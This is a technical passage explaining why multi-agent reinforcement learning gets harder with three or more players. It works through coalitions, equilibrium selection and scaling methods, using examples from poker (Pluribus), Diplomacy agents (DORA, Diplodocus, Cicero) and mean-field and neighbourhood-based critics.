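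Suppose the ring is a clock face, and Alice, Bob and Candy have each learned a different equilibrium. Alice's puts the three of them at 12, 4 and 8 respectively, Bob's at 9, 1 and 5, and Candy's at 6, 10 and 2. Each arrangement is evenly spaced, but when each player follows its own, Alice ends up at 12, Bob at 1 and Candy at 2.

*The Lemonade Stand Game Competition* (Zinkevich, Bowling and Wunder, 2011) describes the original version of the game, which has twelve spots. A player's reward is the distance to its clockwise neighbour plus the distance to its anticlockwise one. Rewards always add up to 24, so evenly spaced players get 8 each. When the players are at 12, 1 and 2, with Bob in the middle, Alice and Candy get 11 each and Bob gets 2, the lowest possible reward. Bob could get 10 by moving to the empty side of the island, so this combination isn't an equilibrium.

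Self-play alone can't solve this problem, because it provides no information about which equilibrium the strangers will play. Ge and colleagues tested self-play in the odd-one-out game against two fixed opponents that picked 0 in 49% of rounds. The better reply is to always pick 1. Depending on the version, self-play settled on always picking 0 in 42% to 52% of 100 runs, even when it started from a perfect copy of the opponents' policy. A no-regret learner that trained directly against the opponents chose 1 every time.

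The difference in reward was tiny in that game but large in the second, which had 30 players and three actions. All versions of self-play settled on an equilibrium action that lost 12.67 a round against the chosen opponents, while the learner that trained against those opponents gained 1. Ge and colleagues designed both games to expose this weakness. Self-play did well in Brown and Sandholm's six-player poker program, so it can work with more than two players, but it is no longer guaranteed to.

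### Coalitions

Two players with opposed rewards have nothing to gain by cooperating. With three players, any two can team up against the third. With $N$ players, the number of groups that include at least two players and leave out at least one is $2^N - N - 2$, which is 0 for two players, 3 for three and 1,012 for ten.

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone, but several players may gain by changing together. *Existence of Multilateral Nash equilibria for families of games* (2026) defines a stronger $k$-lateral equilibrium, in which $k$ players can't gain by changing together either. The odd-one-out game has none for $k = 2$. Its only Nash equilibria are all picking 0, all picking 1, and all choosing at random, each worth 0 to every player. When all pick 0, any two players can switch to 1 together and gain 1 each. When all choose at random, any two can agree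 on a number and gain 0.5 each on average.

Forming such a coalition takes trust, as Hughes and colleagues show with the same game on a different payoff scale. Suppose player 3 always picks 0. Players 1 and 2 then face this choice:

| | Player 2 picks 0 | Player 2 picks 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 picks 0** | 0, 0 | 1, −2 |
| **Player 1 picks 1** | −2, 1 | 1, 1 |

Players 1 and 2 do best if both pick 1. But if player 2 picks 1, player 1 gets 1 either way, and if player 2 picks 0, player 1 loses 2 by picking 1. Policy-gradient learners therefore both drift to 0 unless they start exactly at the outcome where both pick 1. Their failure to cooperate lets player 3 avoid any loss by sticking to a fixed policy. Hughes and colleagues generated 1,000 random symmetric games with three players and two actions. In 54% of them, some fixed policy for one player put the other two in a social dilemma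 of this general kind.

Some programs do find partners without communicating. In the twelve-spot Lemonade Stand game, two players on opposite sides of the island hold the third to a payoff of 6 wherever it goes and share the remaining 18. Random play would put two players opposite each other in about 23% of rounds. Zinkevich and colleagues found this arrangement in 67.6% of rounds in their first competition and 96.7% in their second.

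Munoz de Cote, Chapman and colleagues (2012), in *Automated Planning in Repeated Adversarial Games*, built a program that learns when to stay put and wait for a partner, and when to move opposite one. When they added it to a rerun of the first competition, it came first, averaging 8.58 a round. A program that chose its location at random came last with 6.96. Yet three players who all choose uniformly at random are in equilibrium, because every spot then has the same expected reward. An equilibrium policy can therefore do badly when the other players coordinate with each other.

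### How the first three difficulties compound

Yang and Wang blame the combination of the first three difficulties for the fact that most multi-agent algorithms can handle only two players. Each gets worse as players are added:

- **Non-stationarity.** Each agent faces $N - 1$ changing policies instead of one.
- **Conflicting rewards.** Each agent may have a different partner in mind, and the possible coalitions multiply.
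- **Joint actions.** A two-player zero-sum game needs only one payoff table, since player 2's rewards are player 1's with the sign reversed. A general game needs $N$ tables of $|A|^N$ entries each. With ten actions per player, that is 3,000 numbers for three players and 6 million for six, against 100 for two players in a zero-sum game.

The growth also affects methods that replace actions with stored policies. PSRO repeatedly adds best responses to the stored policies and has to fill in a payoff table with an entry for every combination of one policy per player. With 20 policies per player, there are 400 combinations for two players, 8,000 for three and 64 million for six.

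The difficulties also make one another worse. Suppose players 2 and 3 in the odd-one-out game first randomise independently and then begin to use the same coin flip. Player 1's average reward falls from 0 to −1, although each opponent still picks 0 half the time. An agent that models its opponents one by one would detect no change in either of them. To detect the coalition, it must track how often each combination of their actions occurs, and the number of combinations, $|A|^{N-1}$, grows exponentially with the number of players, $N$. In this game, detecting the coalition wouldn't help player 1, who has no good reply to it.

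### Two meanings of scaling

"Scaling" can mean going from two players to three, which removes guarantees, or from ten to a thousand, which increases the computation needed. The odd-one-out game has only eight joint actions, so a computer can easily list every outcome. But no policy guarantees that player 1 will at least break even on average, so more computing would not help. A thousand agents that share one reward have far too many joint actions to list, even with two actions each. Some joint action is still best for every agent, though finding it may be hopeless.

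V-learning, from Jin and colleagues, avoids the exponential growth in samples needed as players are added, but with more than two players it finds a coarse correlated equilibrium. Ge and colleagues point out that such an equilibrium, like a Nash equilibrium, doesn't protect a player whose opponents follow a different equilibrium.

A larger population can even restore some protection. Suppose a website draws opponents at random from a pool of $M$ players for an $n$-player symmetric zero-sum game with rewards between −1 and 1. Ge and colleagues prove that facing them is almost the same as facing $n-1$ opponents that all use the pool's average policy. The expected reward differs by at most

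$$\frac{2(n-2)^2}{M}$$

For three-player games and a pool of 1,000, that is 0.002. An agent that knows the average policy can then roughly break even by copying it, since players with identical policies earn 0 each by symmetry. This works because random matching rarely puts would-be partners in the same game. The agent still has to learn the average policy, and the pool mustn't change too quickly while it learns.

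### Games where extra players do less harm

In a common-reward game, adding a third player creates no new conflict. The best joint policy is an equilibrium for any number of players, though they may still fail to find it, as in the climbing game.

Potential games extend this to agents with different rewards. A matrix game is a potential game if there is a single function $\Phi$ of the joint action such that, whenever one agent changes its action, its reward and $\Phi$ change by the same amount:

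$$R_i(a_i', a_{-i}) - R_i(a_i, a_{-i}) = \Phi(a_i', a_{-i}) - \Phi(a_i, a_{-i})$$

Suppose ten drivers choose between two roads, and each driver's reward is minus the number of drivers on their road. With $n_1$ drivers on one road and $n_2$ on the other, let $\Phi = -\frac{n_1(n_1+1)}{2} - \frac{n_2(n_2+1)}{2}$. When the split is seven and three, a driver who leaves the busier road raises their reward from −7 to −4, and $\Phi$ also rises by 3, from −34 to −31. If drivers switch one at a time and only when they gain, $\Phi$ rises with every switch, and because it can't rise forever, they reach an equilibrium, here five on each road. The argument works for any number of drivers, but only if they switch one at a time. If all seven leave the busier road at once, the other road ends up with ten.

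In a pairwise zero-sum game, each player plays a separate two-player zero-sum game against each of the others, using the same action in all of them, and adds up the rewards. A player's expected reward depends on each opponent's policy separately, so the opponents gain nothing by coordinating through a random signal that the player can't see. Yang Cai and colleagues proved in 2016 that linear programming efficiently finds a Nash equilibrium of such a game for any number of players. They also showed that the average policies of no-regret learners approach a Nash equilibrium, as they do in two-player zero-sum games.

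Even in these games, a player's payoff can differ between equilibria, which can't happen in two-player zero-sum games. Suppose player 3 must pay 1 to either player 1 or player 2, and the other two have no choices. This is a pairwise zero-sum game, and both of player 3's options are equilibria, since it loses 1 either way. Player 1 gets 1 in one equilibrium and 0 in the other, and can't influence which one occurs.

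## Methods used with many players

No known method restores the two-player guarantees in general for games with three or more players, so researchers have mostly judged their systems by how well they play. For games with a few players, they have combined self-play with search, and have added data on how people play where players need to cooperate. For hundreds or thousands of agents, they have used averages, shared networks and critics that ignore distant agents.

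### Six-player poker

For six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, Brown and Sandholm designed Pluribus to consistently beat strong human players rather than to find an equilibrium. Pluribus first computed a rough strategy for the whole game, called the blueprint, by playing against itself without any human data. It used a form of counterfactual regret minimisation that samples actions instead of traversing the whole game tree. With six players, the method guarantees only that each player's average regret approaches zero, not that the average policies approach a Nash equilibrium.

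To keep the game manageable, Pluribus considered between 1 and 14 bet sizes at each decision and treated similar hands, such as a nine-high straight and a ten-high straight, as identical. Computing the blueprint took eight days on one 64-core server and would have cost about $144 at cloud prices.

During play, Pluribus follows the blueprint in the first betting round and searches for a better strategy after that. The search looks only a limited number of moves ahead, which is risky in a game with hidden information. Suppose player 1 in rock-paper-scissors chooses first, in secret, and its search assumes that player 2 will then play each action a third of the time. Every strategy looks equally good, including always playing rock, which player 2 could beat by always playing paper. Pluribus's search therefore lets every player choose among four ways of playing beyond the point where the search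 stops: the blueprint, and three versions of it that fold, call or raise more often. An unbalanced strategy then scores poorly because at least one of these options does well against it. Pluribus also works out what it would do with every hand it could be holding, so that its bets reveal less about the hand it has.

Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus against professionals who had each won more than $1 million at poker. The win rates are in thousandths of a big blind per hand, after a statistical correction that removes some of the luck:

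| Players at the table | Hands | Pluribus's win rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five professionals, one Pluribus | 10,000 | 48 | 25 |
| One professional, five copies of Pluribus | 10,000 | 32 | 15 |

Thirteen professionals played in the first trial, five at a time over 12 days. In the second, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson played 5,000 hands each. Elias lost 40 big blinds per thousand hands (standard error 22) and Ferguson lost 25 (standard error 20). Both trials' results were significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test, but the first trial's result is imprecise, with a two-sided 95% interval from about −1 to 97.

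Pluribus did well both as the only program at the table and when copies of it filled most of the seats. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues suggest that self-play may have been enough because poker gives players few opportunities to cooperate.

### Diplomacy from scratch

Diplomacy offers many such opportunities. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player wins by controlling 18. On every turn, all players simultaneously give each of their units an order, such as to move, hold or support another unit, which may belong to another player. For a supported attack to work, the support order usually has to match the attacking unit's order exactly. In a draw, each player's score is the square of its centre count divided by the sum of all players' squared counts. Seven equally good players would average 14.3% each.

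In the full game of Diplomacy, players negotiate before each turn. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they have to infer one another's intentions from their moves. With up to 17 units and about 26 possible orders for each, a player may have around $26^{17} \approx 10^{24}$ actions.

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA by self-play without human data. On each turn, it does the following:

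1. A policy network proposes a small set of actions for each player.
2. Regret matching finds an approximate equilibrium among those actions, with a value network estimating how good the resulting positions are.
3. The agent changes the orders of a few neighbouring units at a time and adds any new action that does better against this equilibrium.
4. The policy network learns to propose the equilibrium's actions, and the value network learns its value.

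Local changes matter because good actions are rare. In one position, only two actions could dislodge a key enemy unit, and choosing at random would yield one of them about once in a million tries.

DORA was superhuman in a two-player variant of Diplomacy, France against Austria. In 26 games against top human players, it won all 13 as Austria and averaged 73% as France, the harder side. But a program trained to exploit DORA won about 86% to 90% of games against it, which shows that DORA was still far from equilibrium.

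The seven-player results were very different. The table shows one agent's score against six copies of another. SearchBot adds search to a policy learned from human games. The "human-started" agent used DORA's basic learning method, but it started from networks trained on human games and kept the human policy for proposing actions.

| One agent | Six opponents | Score of the one agent |
|---|---|---|
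| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| Human-started agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-started agent | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | DORA from another training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from another training run | DORA | 3.2% |

The last two rows are evidence that DORA's score of 11% was not simply due to weak play. Both agents came from the same method and differed only in their random seeds, yet each did badly among copies of the other. Their training runs had probably reached different equilibria, as the players in the Lemonade Stand game did. An agent trained to rely on one pattern of attack and support gets little help from players who use another.

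### Staying close to human play

To play well with people, an agent needs to find strong moves without drifting away from human conventions. An algorithm called piKL does this by penalising distance from an "anchor" policy $\tau_i$, which imitates human players:

$$\max_{\pi_i} \; u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i), \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \pi_i(a) \propto \tau_i(a)\, e^{Q_i(a)/\lambda}$$

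Here $u_i$ is the expected result, $Q_i(a)$ is the value of action $a$ against the others' predicted policies, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. piKL resembles magnetic mirror descent with human play as the magnet. Suppose people support a neighbour 90% of the time and attack 10% of the time, and attacking would raise the player's score by 0.05. piKL then attacks about 15% of the time with $\lambda = 0.1$ and about 94% of the time with $\lambda = 0.01$.

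Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) used this idea in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. Their agent, Diplodocus, predicts the other players with values of $\lambda$ drawn at random from a range, since some people follow convention more closely than others. It then chooses its own action with a very low $\lambda$, so in effect it looks for a strong reply to players who behave roughly like people. Diplodocus also plans this way during self-play, which keeps its value network accurate for games with human partners.

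In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, each game had one program and six people, who didn't know which player was the program. The ranks are among the 43 participants with at least five games and use Elo ratings, which adjust for the strength of opponents and the country played:

| Agent | Games | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 50 | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 50 | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
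| Best response to imitated human play | 50 | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | 50 | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

"High" and "Low" refer to the smaller of the two values of $\lambda$ used in training. The difference between Diplodocus and DORA is clear, but the tournament's standard errors are too large to show that Diplodocus is better than the best people or the third agent. However, both versions also beat the third agent by about ten percentage points in games among programs.

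Cicero, the agent in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, extended this approach to the full game with negotiation. A planner picks moves for Cicero and the player it is talking to, and a language model trained on human games writes a message that fits those moves. Filters then remove messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or would hurt Cicero's position.

Conversation affects the planner through the anchor policy, which takes the messages as input. In one position, Cicero, playing France, offered England a truce. When England agreed, Cicero predicted an English retreat with 85% probability and withdrew its own fleet. When England replied with hostility instead, Cicero predicted an attack with about 90% probability and attacked first. Cicero can predict that a player will break a promise, because piKL also accounts for whether breaking it would benefit that player.

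Cicero also has to account for coalitions formed in private. If it predicted each opponent's actions separately, it would miss plans that two of them had made together, the same problem player 1 had in the odd-one-out game. It therefore samples 1,000 combinations of the other players' actions and gives more weight to those that fit a model of coordinated play.

Cicero played 40 games in an online league, where its opponents didn't know they were playing a program. Its average score was 25.8%, against 12.4% for its 82 human opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. These games allowed only five minutes of negotiation per turn, and Bakhtin and colleagues expect longer negotiations to be harder. Cicero's planner also accounted only for a message's effect on the current turn, not for its possible effect on a relationship over the whole game.

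### Where these systems stand now

In 2025, *DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues) reported that a fine-tuned language model had outperformed Cicero at no-press Diplomacy. The model chooses orders one unit at a time, much as the Multi-Agent Transformer chooses actions one agent at a time, so 17 units with 26 orders each give 442 options in total instead of $10^{24}$. DipLLM used an estimated 1.5% as much training data as Cicero, based on the number of graphics processors each system used. But it still relied on older work. Its training games came from DipNet, the agent introduced in *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) and trained on more than 150,000 human games, and the values of the moves came from piKL. The proof that DipLLM's training objective leads to an approximate Nash equilibrium covers only two-player zero-sum games.

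The result concerns Diplomacy without negotiation, but negotiation may have contributed less to Cicero's success than it appears. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) cites an analysis by Wongkamjan and colleagues that attributes this success mainly to Cicero's strategy rather than its communication. *Democratizing Diplomacy* also lets ordinary language models play the full game, including negotiation, without training specific to Diplomacy.

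Agents that stay close to human play have still found new strategies. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, recalls that Diplodocus repeatedly used strategies that experienced players avoid. Zijlstra suspects that people could raise their average scores by adopting one of them.

Brown and Sandholm published pseudocode for Pluribus but withheld the code because people play poker for money. This makes it harder to compare newer poker programs with Pluribus. After the match, Brown called six-player poker the "final milestone" and told Scientific American that the work would move beyond poker.

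### Equilibria for more than two players

Another line of work tries to keep a guarantee without human data. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) stores policies and trains new ones against an equilibrium mixture of them. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) points out that its guarantees don't extend beyond two-player zero-sum games. Joint PSRO (JPSRO), which Marris, Muller and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers*, changes the goal to a correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium. It repeats PSRO's four steps until no player can gain, with two changes. It chooses a coarse correlated equilibrium $\sigma$ of the payoff table, which is a distribution over combinations of stored policies, and it trains each player's new policy against the others' part of $\sigma$:

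$$\pi_i^{\text{new}} \in \arg\max_{\pi_i} \sum_{\pi_{-i}} \sigma(\pi_{-i})\, U_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$$

The other players' policies stay correlated during this training. In the odd-one-out game, player 1 could train against two opponents that always match each other, even though each plays 0 half the time. To reach a correlated equilibrium, the algorithm trains a separate response for each policy that the device might recommend, using $\sigma(\pi_{-i} \mid \pi_i)$ instead of $\sigma(\pi_{-i})$.

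In a game with finitely many deterministic policies, JPSRO converges because it eventually has no new ones to add, though this can take exponentially long. In tests with exact best responses, several versions of JPSRO converged quickly in three-player Kuhn poker, which has two actions per player. The tests used small games and no neural networks.

A game can have many correlated equilibria, so JPSRO needs a rule for choosing one. Marris and colleagues propose the equilibrium that maximises $1 - \sum_{\mathbf{a}} \sigma(\mathbf{a})^2$, which spreads probability as evenly as the equilibrium conditions allow. Every game has exactly one such equilibrium, and a computer can find it in time polynomial in the size of the table. However, the players can earn less in it than in other correlated equilibria. In the game of Chicken with rewards of 0, 2, 6 and 7, under this rule both drivers leave the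 road 26% of the time, only one does 59% of the time, and they crash 15% of the time. Each earns 4.24 on average, compared with 5.25 in the best correlated equilibrium.

After training, the agents also need a shared device to recommend policies, and they have to agree beforehand on the distribution it uses, which strangers won't have done.

### Training against a varied population

An agent that will meet strangers can instead prepare for many kinds of opponent. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which introduced PSRO, warns that a best response to one equilibrium can overfit to it when there are more than two players. For example, an agent that trains only against players at 4 and 8 o'clock in a repeated Lemonade Stand game learns to stand at 12 and has no reason to learn what to do if the others stand at 1 and 2. If it trains against many arrangements,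 it does better by watching where the others stand and moving away from them.

Changing how PSRO weights its stored policies can produce a varied population. With equal weights, each new policy trains against all of them. Another rule, α-Rank, weights each combination of policies by how often players would end up there if they kept switching to better policies. Marris and colleagues also picked a different equilibrium at random in every round, which explored better than picking random mixtures. But a varied population prepares an agent only for opponents that resemble its members. DORA had faced a great many positions in self-play, yet it still met unfamiliar conventions when it played with people.

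### Replacing a crowd by its average

With hundreds of agents, even a payoff table over a few stored policies per agent is far too large. *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2018) replaces the other agents' individual actions with their average. This mean-field approximation comes from physics.

The derivation starts by assuming that agent $i$'s value is an average of its interactions with each of its $N$ neighbours:

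$$Q_i(s, \mathbf{a}) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j} Q_i(s, a_i, a_j)$$

Write each action as a list of numbers, with a 1 for the chosen action and 0 for the rest. The average $\bar a = \frac1N \sum_j a_j$ then gives the share of neighbours taking each action. If $\delta_j = a_j - \bar a$ is neighbour $j$'s difference from the average, Taylor's theorem gives

$$Q_i(s, a_i, a_j) = Q_i(s, a_i, \bar a) + \nabla Q_i(s, a_i, \bar a) \cdot \delta_j + \tfrac12\, \delta_j^\top H_j\, \delta_j$$

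where $H_j$ contains second derivatives. The differences from an average add up to zero, so averaging over the neighbours removes the middle term:

$$Q_i(s, \mathbf{a}) = Q_i(s, a_i, \bar a) + \frac{1}{2N} \sum_j \delta_j^\top H_j\, \delta_j \;\approx\; Q_i(s, a_i, \bar a)$$

With 100 neighbours and ten actions each, the network needs 10 inputs for the neighbours' actions instead of 1,000.

Yang and colleagues argue that the leftover terms are small and tend to cancel out if the agents are similar. They show that each term lies between $-2M$ and $2M$, where $M$ limits how sharply $Q_i$ curves, but this bound does not shrink as $N$ grows. The learner can still avoid the error, because it may choose any function of $\bar a$ that fits the rewards. If the pairwise assumption holds, $\sum_b \bar a_b\, Q_i(s, a_i, b)$, which weights each action $b$ by its share, is exactly right. More generally,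 a function of $\bar a$ can represent any immediate reward that depends only on how many neighbours take each action.

In a small example from Yang and colleagues, nine agents on a 3-by-3 grid, whose edges wrap around, each choose up or down. An agent's reward is the number of its four neighbours that make the same choice, minus 2. If a share $\bar a$ of the neighbours choose up, the agent receives $4\bar a - 2$ for choosing up and $2 - 4\bar a$ for choosing down. Its reward depends only on its own action and this share, so a table of 10 values, for two actions and five possible shares, describes its rewards exactly, although the grid has 512 joint actions.

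### How the error depends on the number of agents

An agent can't see the current average before it acts, so it has to use a prediction. This is where large numbers help. If $N$ agents each independently choose a road with probability $p$, the standard deviation of the share on that road is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

For $p = 0.5$, this is 16 percentage points with ten agents and 1.6 with a thousand. Suppose the delay on the road is the square of the share. Using the expected share would predict a delay of 0.25, but the true average is higher, because crowded days add more delay than quiet days save. The table shows the size of this error when the agents choose independently and when any two agents' choices have a correlation of 0.1:

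| Agents | Error, independent choices | Error, correlation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.025 | 0.048 |
| 100 | 0.0025 | 0.027 |
| 1,000 | 0.00025 | 0.025 |

The error shrinks in proportion to $1/N$ when agents choose independently, but never falls below 0.025 when their choices are correlated. *An Evolutionary Computation Framework for Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Mean-Field Environmental Feedback* (2026) explicitly assumes that neighbours choose independently given the population's average policy, because tracking their correlations would generally be intractable. A coalition or a shared signal violates this assumption regardless of the number of agents.

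The approximation therefore suits large groups of similar agents in which no individual matters much, but fails when it matters who does what. A driver should react differently if the car ahead brakes than if the car behind does, but the average is the same in both cases. *Multi Type Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (2020) partly addresses this with a separate average for each type of agent, such as teammates and opponents. *Partially Observable Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based on Graph-Attention* (2023) weights neighbours by importance, and also notes that the original method assumes every agent has global information. *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that an average of actions also leaves out how the agents are distributed across states, so an agent could know that 60% of an army is attacking but not where.

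### Learning with a moving average

In mean-field Q-learning, each agent chooses actions with probabilities proportional to $\exp(\beta Q_i(s, a_i, \bar a))$, where a larger $\beta$ favours the best action more strongly. (The published formula has a minus sign, which would favour the worst action for positive $\beta$.) After acting, it updates its value for the action it took and the average it observed:

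$$Q_i(s, a_i, \bar a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\, Q_i(s, a_i, \bar a) + \alpha \left[ r_i + \gamma\, v_i(s') \right]$$

where $v_i(s')$ is the expected value of the next state under the current policies.

The average and the agents' policies depend on each other, so agents use the average from the previous step. This can delay their reactions, according to *Hypernetwork-based approach for optimal composition design in partially controlled multi-agent systems* (2025). Suppose 1,000 drivers choose between two roads, and each driver's reward is minus the share of drivers on their road. If 700 took the first road yesterday and everyone responds greedily, all 1,000 take the second today and the first tomorrow. With the random choice rule above, these swings die out if $\beta$ is at most 2 and persist if it is larger.

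Yang and colleagues prove that the method converges to a Nash equilibrium, but only under strong conditions. In every state and at every point in training, the current values must define a game with an equilibrium that is either the best outcome for every agent at once or one where an agent can only gain if the others change their actions. The road game meets neither condition, since each driver would prefer to be alone on a road and would lose if the others joined them. Yang and colleagues found that their method often converged even when the conditions didn't hold. It did well in a resource-allocation task, a model of magnetism and battles between large groups.

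### Sharing one network

Averaging shrinks each network's input, but a thousand agents would still need a thousand networks. With parameter sharing, similar agents use the same network, and each gives it its own observation. If a network has 100,000 weights, the team needs only those 100,000 instead of 100 million. Each step also provides a thousand training examples for the shared network, although examples from the same step may be very similar.

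Agents with the same network and the same observation must choose actions with the same probabilities. This is a problem when they need different roles. Take the two robots at a narrow door, which earn 1 if exactly one goes through, lose 5 if both try and get 0 if both wait. If both go with probability $p$, their average reward is

$$2p(1-p) - 5p^2 = 2p - 7p^2$$

The best they can do is go one time in seven, for an average of 0.14. If each robot also feeds its own number to the network, the network can learn to send robot 1 first, and they earn 1 every time. But this shared network has to represent every role, so it may need to be larger when the agents have very different jobs.

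### Critics limited to nearby agents

MADDPG gives every agent a critic that takes in all the agents' observations and actions. If each agent contributes 25 numbers, then with 100 agents, each critic has 2,500 inputs. Both the number of critics and the number of inputs to each one grow with the number of agents, so the total computation in the critics' first layers grows with the square of the number of agents.

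*Scalable Neighborhood-Based Multi-Agent Actor-Critic* (Jensen and Goppelsroeder, 2026) presents MADDPG-K, which limits each critic's input to the agent itself and its $K$ nearest neighbours, sorted by distance. With $K = 2$, the critic in this example has 75 inputs, whatever the size of the group. MADDPG-K still has to compute the distance between every pair of agents at each step, which means 4,950 distances for 100 agents. But each distance takes only a few additions and multiplications, far fewer than running a neural network.

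Jensen and Goppelsroeder compared MADDPG-K with MADDPG over ten runs each, with $K = 2$ and between 3 and 9 agents. In the Spread task, MADDPG-K did as well as MADDPG with three agents and better with more. Its lead was largest with five agents and shrank as more were added, so they expect MADDPG to do better once there are so many agents that the two nearest neighbours provide too little information. In a task with an adversary, they found no significant difference between the methods.

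These tests don't show that the method works in large groups. Jensen and Goppelsroeder measured only running time when they added more agents. In that informal test, MADDPG-K's advantage widened beyond 45 agents. In the adversary task, each agent's observation includes the positions of all the others, so the critic still receives some information about distant agents, and its input grows with the group. The input would stay the same size only if the observations were local too.

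Distance is also an imperfect measure of relevance. Trading programs have no physical locations, and a distant goalkeeper may matter more than a nearby teammate. Jensen and Goppelsroeder suggest learning a measure of relatedness instead. They also tried a single critic shared by groups of cooperating agents, but it did worse than independent learning.

### Sequence models with a thousand agents

Local critics and averages discard information about individual agents. Sequence models are designed to keep this information by processing the agents one after another. The Multi-Agent Transformer does this with attention, which compares every agent with every other. A thousand agents therefore require about a million comparisons at each layer.

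Sable, which Mahjoub and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces attention with a mechanism called retention. The network can carry forward a fixed-size summary and update it with each agent and time step, instead of comparing all pairs. The summary also gives the agents a memory of earlier steps. In their tests, Sable outperformed earlier methods on 34 of 45 cooperative tasks. It kept its performance with more than a thousand agents, and its memory use grew only in proportion to their number.

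Like the Multi-Agent Transformer, Sable needs the agents' observations in one place while they act. That is practical for a fleet under one operator, but not for competing companies or for robots that lose contact. Its tests showed that one network can coordinate a thousand agents with shared rewards, but they did not establish whether agents with conflicting goals would reach a good outcome.
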